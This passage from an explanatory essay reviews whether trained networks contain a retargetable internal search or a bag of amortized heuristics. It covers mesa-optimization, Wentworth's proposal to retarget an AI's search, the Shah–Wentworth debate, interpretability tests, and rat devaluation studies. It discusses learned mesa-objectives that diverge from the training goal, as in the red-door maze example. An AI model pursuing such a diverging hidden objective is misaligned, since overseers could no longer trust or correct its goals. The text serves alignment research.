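# Telling internal search with a separable evaluator from amortized heuristics in neural networks

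## What counts as search, and what counts as an amortized heuristic

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a chess position or a passage of text, into an output, such as a move or the next word. Its computation depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Programmers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce it. The resulting network performs well, often without anyone knowing how.

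A network can choose well by search or by amortized heuristics. In search, it generates several options, scores them against a criterion and selects one based on the scores. With amortized heuristics, it applies rules learned in training that go directly from the situation to an answer, without comparing options. Someone who plans a route to the office on a map is searching, while a commuter who follows a habitual route is using a heuristic. Both reach the office, so an observer who sees only their arrival can't tell which method each used. If the office moves across town, the map reader will look up a new route, while the commuter will walk to the old building.

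### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the definition that later writers mostly start from, even if they then dispute it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Both conditions concern internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues take a similar view of image classifiers, which are heavily optimized by training but in general do no optimizing themselves.

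Their terms are still in use. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and a trained network that itself runs an optimization is a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective, the criterion it uses in its search, need not match the training loss. In one of their examples, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either goal would lead it to the door in the training mazes, but the two would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also notes that the inner objective and the training loss only have to agree on the training data, and extends this point to networks that merely predict the next word.

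Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies, and suppose training has P bits to spend. The environment comes in N varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself at run time uses up f(x) of the budget. Training has to spread the remaining P − f(x) over all N varieties, whereas the network can point its own x bits at whichever variety it is facing. Each variety therefore gets

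(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If training settles on the x that makes this sum largest, one more bit of run-time search is worth having for as long as it costs training fewer than N bits to install. Diverse environments favour search, then, and uniform ones favour tuned rules. Tic-tac-toe needs nothing more than rules.

The model rests on simplifying assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable, and they describe some pressures that favour search and others that favour heuristics. A preference for short programs favours search, since a general maze-solving algorithm is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A preference for fast programs favours rules worked out beforehand. Developers also tend to spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, which again favours doing the work in advance. The theory therefore doesn't settle what any particular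 network does, and inspection was not much help in 2019 either. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the lack of a general, precise definition of "optimizer" would make it hard to check whether a given model was one.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge later drew a similar line with terms from statistics, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimization works out the best answer at the moment someone needs it. Write x for the situation, y for a possible answer, and f(y; x) for the cost of giving that answer in that situation. A direct optimizer computes

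y⋆(x) = arg min over y of f(y; x)

which is the answer with the lowest cost for this one x. (Where the criterion is a value and not a cost, flip the sign.) The minimization starts afresh with every new situation, and it needs access to f each time.

Amortized optimization does the work in advance. Take a stock of situations x together with their best answers y⋆(x), and fit a function h, with weights θ, that maps situations to answers:

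θ⋆ = arg min over θ of the average over x of ‖y⋆(x) − h(x; θ)‖²

After training, answering means computing h(x; θ⋆) once. The minimization in the formula is over weights during training, not over answers during use, and computing h does not involve evaluating f. The method is called "amortized" because the computation spent on training is spread over many later answers. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of an image model trained on handwritten digits, where amortized prediction handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds.

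Training does not require solved examples. Amos also describes adjusting θ to make the average of f(h(x; θ); x) small, and some reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, takes this form. The objective then shapes the network throughout training, but the finished network may contain only the answers that the objective favoured, with no representation of the objective itself. Describing a network as "trained to maximize reward" therefore leaves open what it computes.

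An amortized heuristic is a learned mapping from situation to answer that stores the results of earlier optimization and compares no options when it runs. A network may contain many narrow heuristics, each raising or lowering the score of some output. Researchers call such a collection a bag of heuristics, and its summed effects can produce behaviour that looks like a single, simple algorithm.

The discussion under *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* compares two ways to use a reward model, a second network that grades a language model's answers. Developers can have the language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest grade, which is direct optimization. Or they can train the language model against the grades until its first answer tends to be good, which amortizes the same criterion. If they then replace the reward model with a different one, the system that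 filters answers follows the new grades immediately, but the trained model behaves as before until someone retrains it.

Many real systems combine search with amortized heuristics. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it uses f while it runs, for instance by starting from a learned guess and improving it with a few steps that lower f. Millidge notes that the Go program AlphaGo is also a hybrid, in which a tree search examines possible continuations of the game while learned functions help select which moves to examine and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

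People disagree about whether a network can do direct optimization internally when no programmer has built in the search. Millidge doubted that networks could do powerful versions of it, because a standard network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, and tree search needs loops and branches. He allowed that search might form across several passes, when a language model writes something down and then reads it back. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of loop-free networks is large and rich. The commenter added that language models imitate goal-seeking humans rather well, and took this to suggest something close to search within a pass. Another commenter objected that, with enough training, a set of heuristics might look just as goal-directed. The objection seems right, because both hypotheses predict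 competent behaviour on familiar cases.

### Four criteria

*Searching for Search*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes typical search processes as generating candidate solutions, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to narrow them down. These three features, plus a condition on the evaluator, give four criteria.

1. Candidates exist. The system represents options before it makes the choice, and any of them can still lose.
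2. An evaluator scores them against some criterion.
3. Selection depends on the scores. Had a score been different, the choice could have been different.
4. The evaluator is separable. One can change or replace it, and the generator (the part that proposes candidates) and the selector go on working, now towards the new criterion.

A system that meets the first three criteria is searching. The fourth also requires the search target to be separate from the search procedure, as it generally is in hand-written algorithms. For example, a route finder takes its destination as an input, so the same code can search for a route to any other destination. *Searching for Search* argues that a general-purpose search would need this separation because it must accept many different targets. It adds that even a system with one final target may need this flexibility if it breaks problems into subproblems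 with their own targets. This argument is about why the separation would be useful, and is not evidence that training produces it.

Almost any classifier meets the first three criteria if they are read loosely. Its last layer assigns a number to each possible label, and the program outputs the label with the largest number, so there are candidates, scores and a selection. Few people who worry about networks that search have this in mind. A stricter reading requires the network to represent its candidates somewhere before the output, and to score them by assessing them. This reading is better, but it does not sharply separate search from heuristics. That is one reason to give so much attention to separability, which an experimenter can at least try to test.

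A network can also compare candidates in the strict sense without having an evaluator that anyone can swap out. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information moves only forward through the layers during a pass. If the network needs a scoring routine at several depths, it must therefore learn a separate copy for each, as *Searching for Search* points out. Editing one copy leaves the others scoring by the old criterion. The weights that compute the score may also do other work, such as recognizing chess pieces, so that editing the criterion damages this recognition too.

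Each of the four is a matter of degree. A system may generate two candidates or two thousand, and a score may decide the choice or only influence it. *Searching for Searching for Search* gives the extreme example of a thermostat, which could be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes selection processes, which try out explicit options and get feedback on each, from controllers, which follow only one path and need not represent a target anywhere. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. He offers no formal definition and gives several reasons why the boundary is blurry. A chess program is a controller because every move in the game counts, but it chooses each move by running a selection process.

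### Three routes

A made-up case shows that a chooser can meet some of the criteria without meeting others. Three routes lead from a junction, one to an apple worth 3, one to bread worth 2 and one to a lump of coal worth 0. Four choosers stand at the junction.

The full searcher lists the routes, checks what lies at the end of each and what that is worth today, and takes the best route. The lookup table holds a single entry, "apple route". The score-keeper stored a number for each route during training (3, 2 and 0) and takes the route with the largest number. The pruned searcher works like the full searcher, except that its generator has learned not to propose the coal route, which was never worth proposing in training.

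All four go to the apple. Then the values change to 0, 2 and 5.

| Chooser | Apple 3, bread 2, coal 0 | Apple 0, bread 2, coal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full searcher | apple | coal |
| Lookup table | apple | apple |
| Score-keeper | apple | apple |
| Pruned searcher | apple | bread |

The lookup table's choice doesn't change because the table contains nothing that the new values could affect. The score-keeper's choice doesn't change either, although it has candidates, scores and a selection that follows the scores. It scores routes rather than goods, so a change in the value of coal leaves its scores the same. An experimenter could send it to the coal by overwriting the three scores by hand. But a network that meets millions of situations would need new scores for all of them, and no single place in it would store coal's new value of 5. How separable an evaluator is depends largely on how much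 one has to rewrite when a value changes.

The pruned searcher's evaluator scores options correctly by the new values, and its selector works as it should. It still picks a good worth 2 when one worth 5 was available, because its generator encodes part of the old goal. Someone who saw only that it picked bread might conclude that the change of values had partly failed, and look for the fault in the wrong place.

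People seem to work somewhat like the pruned searcher. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments with 3,972 participants. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. Of these dishes, 66% rated above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general and 13% below it. Ratings of suitability after surgery were split much more evenly, with 49% above the midpoint and 33% below. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). Morris and colleagues conclude that people generate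 options using a stored value from past experience and then choose among them using a value worked out for the occasion. The lists are retrospective self-reports, so they may miss dishes that came to mind very briefly.

Their simulations suggest why this division of labour would be useful. With 1,000 possible actions and a penalty for evaluating each one, the agents that earned the most reward evaluated only 2 to 12 candidates, picked by stored value, whenever stored and current values were correlated but not identical. A network under pressure to save computation could plausibly develop the same division of labour. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* suggests that some evaluation may already happen while options are forming, in which case the boundary between generator and evaluator is not sharp.

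### Looking inside a network

Since behaviour on familiar cases can't separate the four choosers, researchers examine the network's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the field tries to find out which algorithm a model implements, and how its methods have moved from observing a network towards intervening in it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out the field's working assumption that the parts of a network together implement algorithms which humans can describe, at least to some degree. Asking whether a network searches relies on that assumption, and it may be that neither "search" nor "amortized heuristic" describes some networks well.

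Game-playing networks often have two outputs on a shared body. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head predicts the final result of the game. Engines use the policy head as the generator and the value head as the evaluator in a tree search that programmers wrote. This doesn't imply that the policy head uses the value head, or anything like it, when it runs without that search.

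A linear probe tests whether a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output, contain some piece of information. The researcher fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the information, for example which square a piece will move to next, and checks the predictions on fresh cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that could read "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero. Such a probe might be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety, and even a correct reading would not prove that the network uses the concept.

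Ablation tests whether the network uses a component. The researcher switches the component off, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and sees what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is a more specific test, in which the researcher records an activation while the network processes one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced. In the three-route case, the researcher might record the activation that seems to carry "coal is worth 5" and insert it in a run where coal is worth 0. If the chooser turns towards the coal, the activation matters to the choice.

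*Searching for Search* points out that features in a network depend on one another, so it may be impossible for an intervention to change one belief without disturbing many others. It also warns that failing to find search doesn't rule it out. A chess network may search over threats it needs to meet rather than over moves, and an experimenter who looks for candidate moves will then find nothing, even though the network is searching.

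### Goals

Interest in this distinction comes largely from arguments about whether trained networks have goals. One way to attribute goals is by behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition of this kind, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes for the goal predicts what it does. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese scores high, and so does the lookup table at the junction, as long as nobody changes the values. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that an outsider can assign an objective to any system, even a bottle cap, if "behave exactly as you do" counts as an objective.

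Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, whether one looks at a system's behavior or its internals, it is unclear how to tell one goal from a slightly more detailed one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. This is a real difficulty for evaluators too, since a part that scores apples highly might be scoring fruit, or red things. But the claim that a network has a separable evaluator is narrower than the claim that it has a goal. It concerns whether a particular part exists and what happens when that part is changed, so an experiment can produce evidence against it.

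A network without a separable evaluator could still be dangerous. Demski argues that a controller might push the world hard in some direction with no internal search, much as a plant achieves complicated ends without any apparent representation of them, and that the result could be severe misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. A network without a separable evaluator would, however, have no single place to read its goal from, and no place to write a new one in order to retarget it without retraining.

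## The proposal to retarget a network's internal search

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed writing a new goal directly into an AI's internal search. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Alignment proposals often consisted of an elaborate training scheme and a remark that the scheme would work better with good interpretability tools, which show what a network computes. Wentworth (2022) argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that anyone who had such tools could skip the scheme and edit the AI in three steps.

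1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at. This might be human values, the user's intention or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction).
2. Find the AI's internal search process.
3. Point the search at the concept, by rewiring the process or setting its input.

Wentworth calls this proposal "Just Retarget the Search". Step 3 replaces the evaluator's criterion and relies on the generator and selector working as before, so the proposal needs a separable evaluator.

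Step 1 assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the target. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different minds end up with the same concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates it with a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so after a short time the only facts about the initial state that still help predict the gas are its energy, its volume and the number of particles. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas by those quantities. It is much less clear that "what the user intends" is such a summary.

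Step 2 assumes that training has produced a search that can accept many different goals. Here Wentworth relies on the argument in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) that varied tasks and a preference for short programs push training towards networks that search.

If both assumptions hold, Wentworth claims, the edit completely removes the inner alignment problem. This is the risk that a network ends up with a different objective from the one its trainers used, like the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. Engineers would set the objective directly instead of relying on training to produce it. The outer alignment problem, choosing a target that is safe to optimize, would remain. Wentworth would not try the method on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The target might also stop working if the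 AI's concepts changed as it learned more. He expected that engineers would probably have to write the target in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and that they would have to repeat the edit during training, before a half-formed search could make the AI misaligned.

He also finds it reassuring that, if the assumptions fail, an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That depends on whether dangerous intelligence requires such a search. Demski points out that controllers can push hard in one direction without searching, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

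In an update at the end of 2025, Wentworth still described the plan as looking through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retargeting the search. He also said that how networks represent the structure of the world is still a wide-open question. One commenter on the update doubts that an AI will have the right concepts. The commenter argues that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally only to minds built like human ones, and that an AI may have no simple concept of what people would want after reflection. If so, a network could have a perfectly separable evaluator but no suitable concept to give it as a target.

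### Why training might produce a search that accepts many goals

Many readers took "search" to mean listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune". Five days after the proposal, he published *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* to explain that he meant something broader. A general-purpose search takes any of a wide range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not handle every possible problem. It is only the planning part of an intelligent system, which must also gather information and carry out its plans.

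His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores but few free slots in the person's calendar, so they look for a slot first, then pick a store near wherever they will be at that time. Frozen food has to go home quickly, which favours a slot at the end of the day. The person works on one constraint at a time, ruling out many plans at once, rather than comparing a thousand complete trips.

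One commenter thought this definition too wide because it might include the standard method for fitting a line to data, which inverts a matrix and returns the best line for whatever data it receives, without comparing candidates. The commenter would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that propose options and weigh them, which is close to its meaning in the four criteria. A network might accept new goals without representing a list of candidates anywhere, so an experiment that found no candidates would not show that the network can't be retargeted.

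Wentworth's argument for expecting such a search begins with compactness. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take any value, so many settings of the network implement that policy and training is more likely to find one of them. An AI that meets varied problems also has to be general. He argues that these two pressures should make training favor a few general pieces over many specialized ones.

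Up to this point the argument follows Hubinger and colleagues. Wentworth then argues that the goal would be replaceable because search involves solving subproblems, an argument *Searching for Search* later took up. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will look for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento or San Francisco. A routine with "Seattle" built into it is useless for these, whereas one that takes the destination as an input can call itself on all of them, so training would favour it.

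A search also needs shortcuts to be fast enough, and shortcuts tend to be specialized. Wentworth calls these shortcuts heuristics; they guide a search, whereas an amortized heuristic replaces one. He gives two reasons why a search could use heuristics and still accept many goals.

The first reason is that a system can generate heuristics as it needs them, by a method called problem relaxation. The system ignores most of the constraints on a problem, solves the easy version, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to which corridors to try first in the real maze. The same method produces "find a free slot first" for the grocery trip.

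The other reason is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person does well to set the time first when planning a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema. Physical law, money and the number of hours in a day constrain nearly every plan, so heuristics that come from these constraints should be useful for many goals.

The compactness step drew the sharpest criticism in the comments. One commenter argued that networks generalize because training penalizes large weights, and that small weights are not the same as a short program. The commenter also asked why, if so many parameters are free to vary, people can't shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice they managed perhaps a factor of 2 before performance fell sharply. Someone replied that a factor of 2 already implies a lot of freedom, and that the free directions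 may be combinations of parameters, which people can't remove just by deleting individual parameters. The critic's point about recursion seems harder to answer. Recursion's advantage applies to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. A transformer that has to store a separate copy of a routine at each depth saves much less by making the routine reusable. Even so, the critic ended up considering A*-like algorithms inside networks considerably more likely than before.

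### The exchange with Rohin Shah

The most detailed dispute took place in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called retargeting an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated alignment schemes, partly because they don't assume that the AI contains a retargetable search. He thought that assumption would probably be false in the systems people care about. He also preferred schemes that can use weak interpretability tools. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one might point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could read out its whole goal. Wentworth agreed that these were the right points to argue about.

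When another commenter, Evan Murphy, asked why he expected no such search, Shah gave two reasons. First, a claim that intelligence works in one particular way should start with a low probability, and he found the arguments for this one fairly weak. Second, search takes more computation than heuristics. A model with 10^15 arithmetic operations to spend can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans it came up with.

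The generator could do far more of the selection than the evaluator. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, and singling out one plan among 10^100 takes about 332 of them. Choosing the best of a million candidates supplies about 20, so the generator must have supplied the other 312. If training tuned the generator to the old goal, a new criterion would control only the last 20 bits. This is the pruned searcher's problem on a much larger scale. The generator's share would be smaller if many of the plans were acceptable.

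Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking only of brute-force search, and asked what he thought of A*. A* looks for the shortest path to a goal by always extending the partial path with the lowest g + h, where g is the length of the path so far and h, called the heuristic, is an estimate of the distance left. A good heuristic lets A* skip most of the possible paths.

Shah answered that A* supports his objection. Retargeting an A* search means changing both the goal and the heuristic, because a good heuristic is very specific to its goal and setting. He expected heuristics in a powerful AI to be even more specialized. Someone who knew exactly which goal to install would still not know how to rewrite the heuristic to match it.

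Wentworth responded with the argument from relaxation, which he then expanded in the post on general-purpose search. He argued that the system can generate heuristics itself and that many of them don't depend on the goal. Whether this answers the objection depends on how the network computes h. If it calculates the straight-line distance from the current point to whatever destination it receives, a new destination updates every estimate. But if training has stored the number of steps from each point to one particular exit, a new exit makes all the stored numbers wrong. The search will then waste effort heading for the old exit first, even though it has been given a new goal. Stored distances can also be far more accurate than straight-line distances, which ignore walls, so training that rewards efficiency may favor them.

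Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In the first, one part of the AI chooses subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. The difficult part is then aligning whatever chooses the subgoals, and retargeting doesn't obviously help with that. In the second, the whole AI is a single search for one fixed goal. Since the goal never changes, training should fill the system with shortcuts that work only for that goal, rather than keep the search general.

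He also asked whether someone with full access to an adult human's brain could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected that they could not. Wentworth said they basically could, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human, since the person would relentlessly pursue a single aim and its subgoals. As evidence, he described a colleague whose job over two years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation rules for a website and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People take on new goals like these all the time. But Wentworth conceded that most people spend most of their time working from stored answers.

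Wentworth preferred a design in which the search is roughly a subroutine. Shah asked what the subroutine's goal would be, given that some part of the AI keeps assigning it new ones. He asked why removing that part and installing a fixed target, if that was the plan, wouldn't cripple the AI. He also asked why, if the AI would still work, training had not already installed a fixed concept of reward in the same place.

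Wentworth answered that only the "outermost call" needs a new target. A search that solves subproblems by calling itself has a top-level goal and many temporary ones beneath it. Someone who changes the top-level goal can leave the search to set whatever subgoals the new goal requires.

Shah accepted that a trained program could plausibly be built like this, and that his objection about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a program, although he was unsure where its concepts would be stored. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing "a more cursory role". The remaining disagreement was about which design training produces, which an argument over architecture can't settle.

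The outermost-call reply also makes step 2 harder, because an engineer has to find the search and then work out which of its goals is the outermost. If the engineer changed a subgoal by mistake, the system would pursue the new target until it finished or abandoned that subproblem, then return to its original goal. A brief experiment could end before that happened, making the change look successful.

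### The case for a bag of heuristics

On the opposing view, a trained network is mostly a collection of heuristics, and any search it does adds little. Even Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models of 2019 were "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Mark Xu, another commenter on the retargeting proposal, argued that specialized methods multiply speed rather than saving a fixed amount of time. Sorting a list by trying random orders becomes impractical as the list grows, while quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem, takes time almost in proportion to the list's length. If specialized heuristics bring comparable gains on most tasks, a fully general algorithm can't compete. Xu also gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could be given a new goal but would then lose the use of many of its shortcuts.

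Training also has to be able to find the algorithm. Under gradient descent, the usual training method, each small change has to reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a search algorithm may need much of its machinery in place before it brings any benefit. A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* roughly estimates that if a solution consists of 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them fit together, the number of training steps grows like e^(1000c), where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If training can assemble the same solution from useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the number grows like e^(50c). The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it, but the general point is sound. A narrow rule such as "take an undefended queen" reduces the loss immediately, while a planner that can propose moves but can't yet compare them may not reduce it at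 all.

A commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026), a post that describes language models as large collections of short computations, offers a related explanation. Evolution keeps random changes that help over a whole lifetime, so it can select an ability that is slightly useful in a thousand situations. Gradient descent computes each change from performance on particular training examples, which may bias it towards rules that fit those examples. The commenter calls the idea unpolished. One weakness is that gradient descent averages over many examples, so it can also favor a change that helps a little on all of them.

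Perhaps the best argument against the proposal is that a network that always pursues the same goal gains nothing from being able to pursue others. Wentworth's answer is recursion, which helps only if the network breaks problems into subproblems of the same type and reuses one routine to solve them. If it does neither, training doesn't reward it for having a replaceable goal.

### The reply from generalization

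Defenders of the search hypothesis reply that the AI systems worth worrying about must cope with new situations. One commenter on the general-purpose search post observed that real-world agents often face problems unlike any they have met before, so they can't have memorized even a roughly correct response. If failing at such problems is fatal, selection favours generality directly. Another, replying to Xu, argued that large networks trained on sufficiently diverse data find techniques that work beyond that data, and that a system without such techniques would not count as generally intelligent.

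Xu answered that generality can be very uneven. Humans are general, yet they are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and evolution has made them far better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. Similarly, an AI retargeted to human values might pursue them much less well than it pursued its old goal, and lose out to AIs that nobody had edited. The other commenter expected less competition, because people with tools good enough to retarget one AI could retarget all the relevant ones, and those AIs would serve human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought that even moderate competition would matter, because the gap in ability between retargeted and unedited AIs might be as large as the gap between an older machine-learning method and modern training.

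The generalization argument is strong against a crude lookup table but weaker as support for a separable evaluator, because handling new situations and accepting new goals are different abilities. A chess network that plays well in new positions has generalized across situations with a single goal, which many narrow rules, combined in new ways, might achieve. One commenter on the lookup-table post saw no conflict between generalization and shallow circuits, and another held that a network may generalize deeply in places while relying mostly on short circuits. Training on many different goals would be better evidence for Wentworth's case, since giving a network its goal as part of its input favors keeping the goal separate from the machinery that pursues it.

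Reading the search's target might be useful even if engineers can't replace it. A commenter on the proposal suggested that they could restart training with different settings until the target was the one they wanted. This is less demanding than retargeting, since they would only have to find and interpret the evaluator.

### The 2019 chess conjecture

The search hypothesis makes one of its clearest predictions about chess. In 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi were hybrids like AlphaGo, which combined a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought these games might only be adequately solvable this way. They conjectured that if someone could train a straightforward DQN agent to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. A DQN agent is a network that learns from rewards to estimate how good each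 available action is, with no search attached.

The reasoning applies the argument from diverse environments to chess, which branches so widely that most positions in a game are new. A footnote adds the condition "assuming reasonable computational constraints", which is needed because an impossibly large table of positions and moves could play perfectly without searching.

Networks have since learned to play strong chess without a programmed search, so researchers can look inside one to test the conjecture. Good play alone doesn't confirm it, because learned rules may go further in chess than anyone expected in 2019. Finding a tree search inside would confirm the conjecture but not the retargeting proposal, because the evaluator might be inseparable from the network's knowledge of how to win at chess.

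### Observations that would favour each side

Changing the task can help separate the hypotheses if the experimenter chooses the right change. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, will be a better predictor of success for language models than for humans. The paper's example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. A model that plays chess well but chmess badly, even though the games are about equally hard, would fit the theory.

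But the same result would be weak evidence against Wentworth's view. His general-purpose search relies on a model of its environment and on heuristics suited to that environment. Both would fit less well if the rules of chess changed, so even a network that does search might play chmess badly until it adapted. He predicts flexibility about goals, so the fair test is to keep the rules and change the goal, for instance by asking a chess network to lose its queen as quickly as possible without any new training.

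| Change | General-purpose search | Search with proposals tuned to the old goal | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal, same rules | Pursues the new goal well | Picks the best of a poor set of options | Mostly continues as before |
| Same goal, new rules | May do badly until it adapts | May do badly until it adapts | Does badly where old rules of thumb mislead |
| Same goal and rules, unfamiliar position | Does worse as the position needs more search | Does worse if good options look unusual | Does worse as the position resembles training less |

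If the network doesn't take a goal as input, the experimenter must edit its activations or weights to give it a new one. Wentworth's view would gain the most support if one small edit, in one place, made the network competently pursue, in many different situations, a goal it was never trained on. Evidence that the network uses the same internal machinery for different subgoals would also support him, since his argument depends on a reusable routine. Shah's expectations would gain support if the network followed the edit only in familiar surroundings, or if its choices changed while the options it considered stayed tied to the old goal. The best evidence for the bag of heuristics would be that each change in behaviour needs its own edit and no shared component alters all the behaviours.

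A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The experimenter may have changed a subgoal and missed the outermost search call, or changed only one copy of an evaluator that the network stores at several depths. A successful edit can also mislead if the new goal was common in training, because the edit may have switched the network from one stored heuristic to another.

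## Tests for a separate evaluator

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before large neural networks existed. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects that particular food and wants it, or only because pressing was rewarded before. As long as the food stays good, the rat would press the lever in either case. Psychologists distinguish the two explanations with reward revaluation. They change how much the rat values the food, then check whether its choices adjust before it has any new practice with the lever.

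### Devalued food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and a control group averse to the other food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), Adams and Dickinson created the aversion by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

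Afterwards the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, a condition psychologists call extinction. Food had to be withheld because a rat acting purely on habit could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing now had an unpleasant result. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general does not explain the difference.

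A bare link between seeing the lever and pressing it contains no information about which food follows, so becoming ill from that food could not weaken the link. The rats' pressing must have depended on some representation of the food. This dependence can fade with practice. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reviews evidence that animals, given enough training and the right conditions, keep working for food they no longer want. Their behavior, at first based on the outcome, has become something like an amortized heuristic.

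A negative result can be misleading, however. Balleine and his coauthors trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, straight after their only session with sugar. The rest received it six hours later, too late for the illness to devalue the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. That would usually mark the first action as a habit, but in another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also did less of the first action. The sugar's new value apparently did not reach whatever controlled that action until the rats had tasted the sugar again. An experimenter who revalues an outcome for a neural network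 could likewise conclude that the network has no evaluator when the evaluator never received the new value.

A positive result doesn't prove that the animal thinks ahead, either. Suppose it has stored, for each action a, how much of each outcome o it can expect to follow. Call this number M(a, o), and call the outcome's current worth R(o). The value of the action is then

Q(a) = Σ M(a, o) · R(o), summed over the outcomes.

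In reinforcement learning, a successor representation is a stored prediction of where each action leads. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that values computed from one are sensitive to devaluation. If one outcome loses value, the value of every action that leads to it drops immediately, without any step-by-step simulation of the future. But the stored predictions are a kind of habit, and if someone changed which action led where, they would be wrong until the animal relearned them. Revaluation is therefore better evidence for a replaceable set of values, R, than for look-ahead.

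### The two-step task

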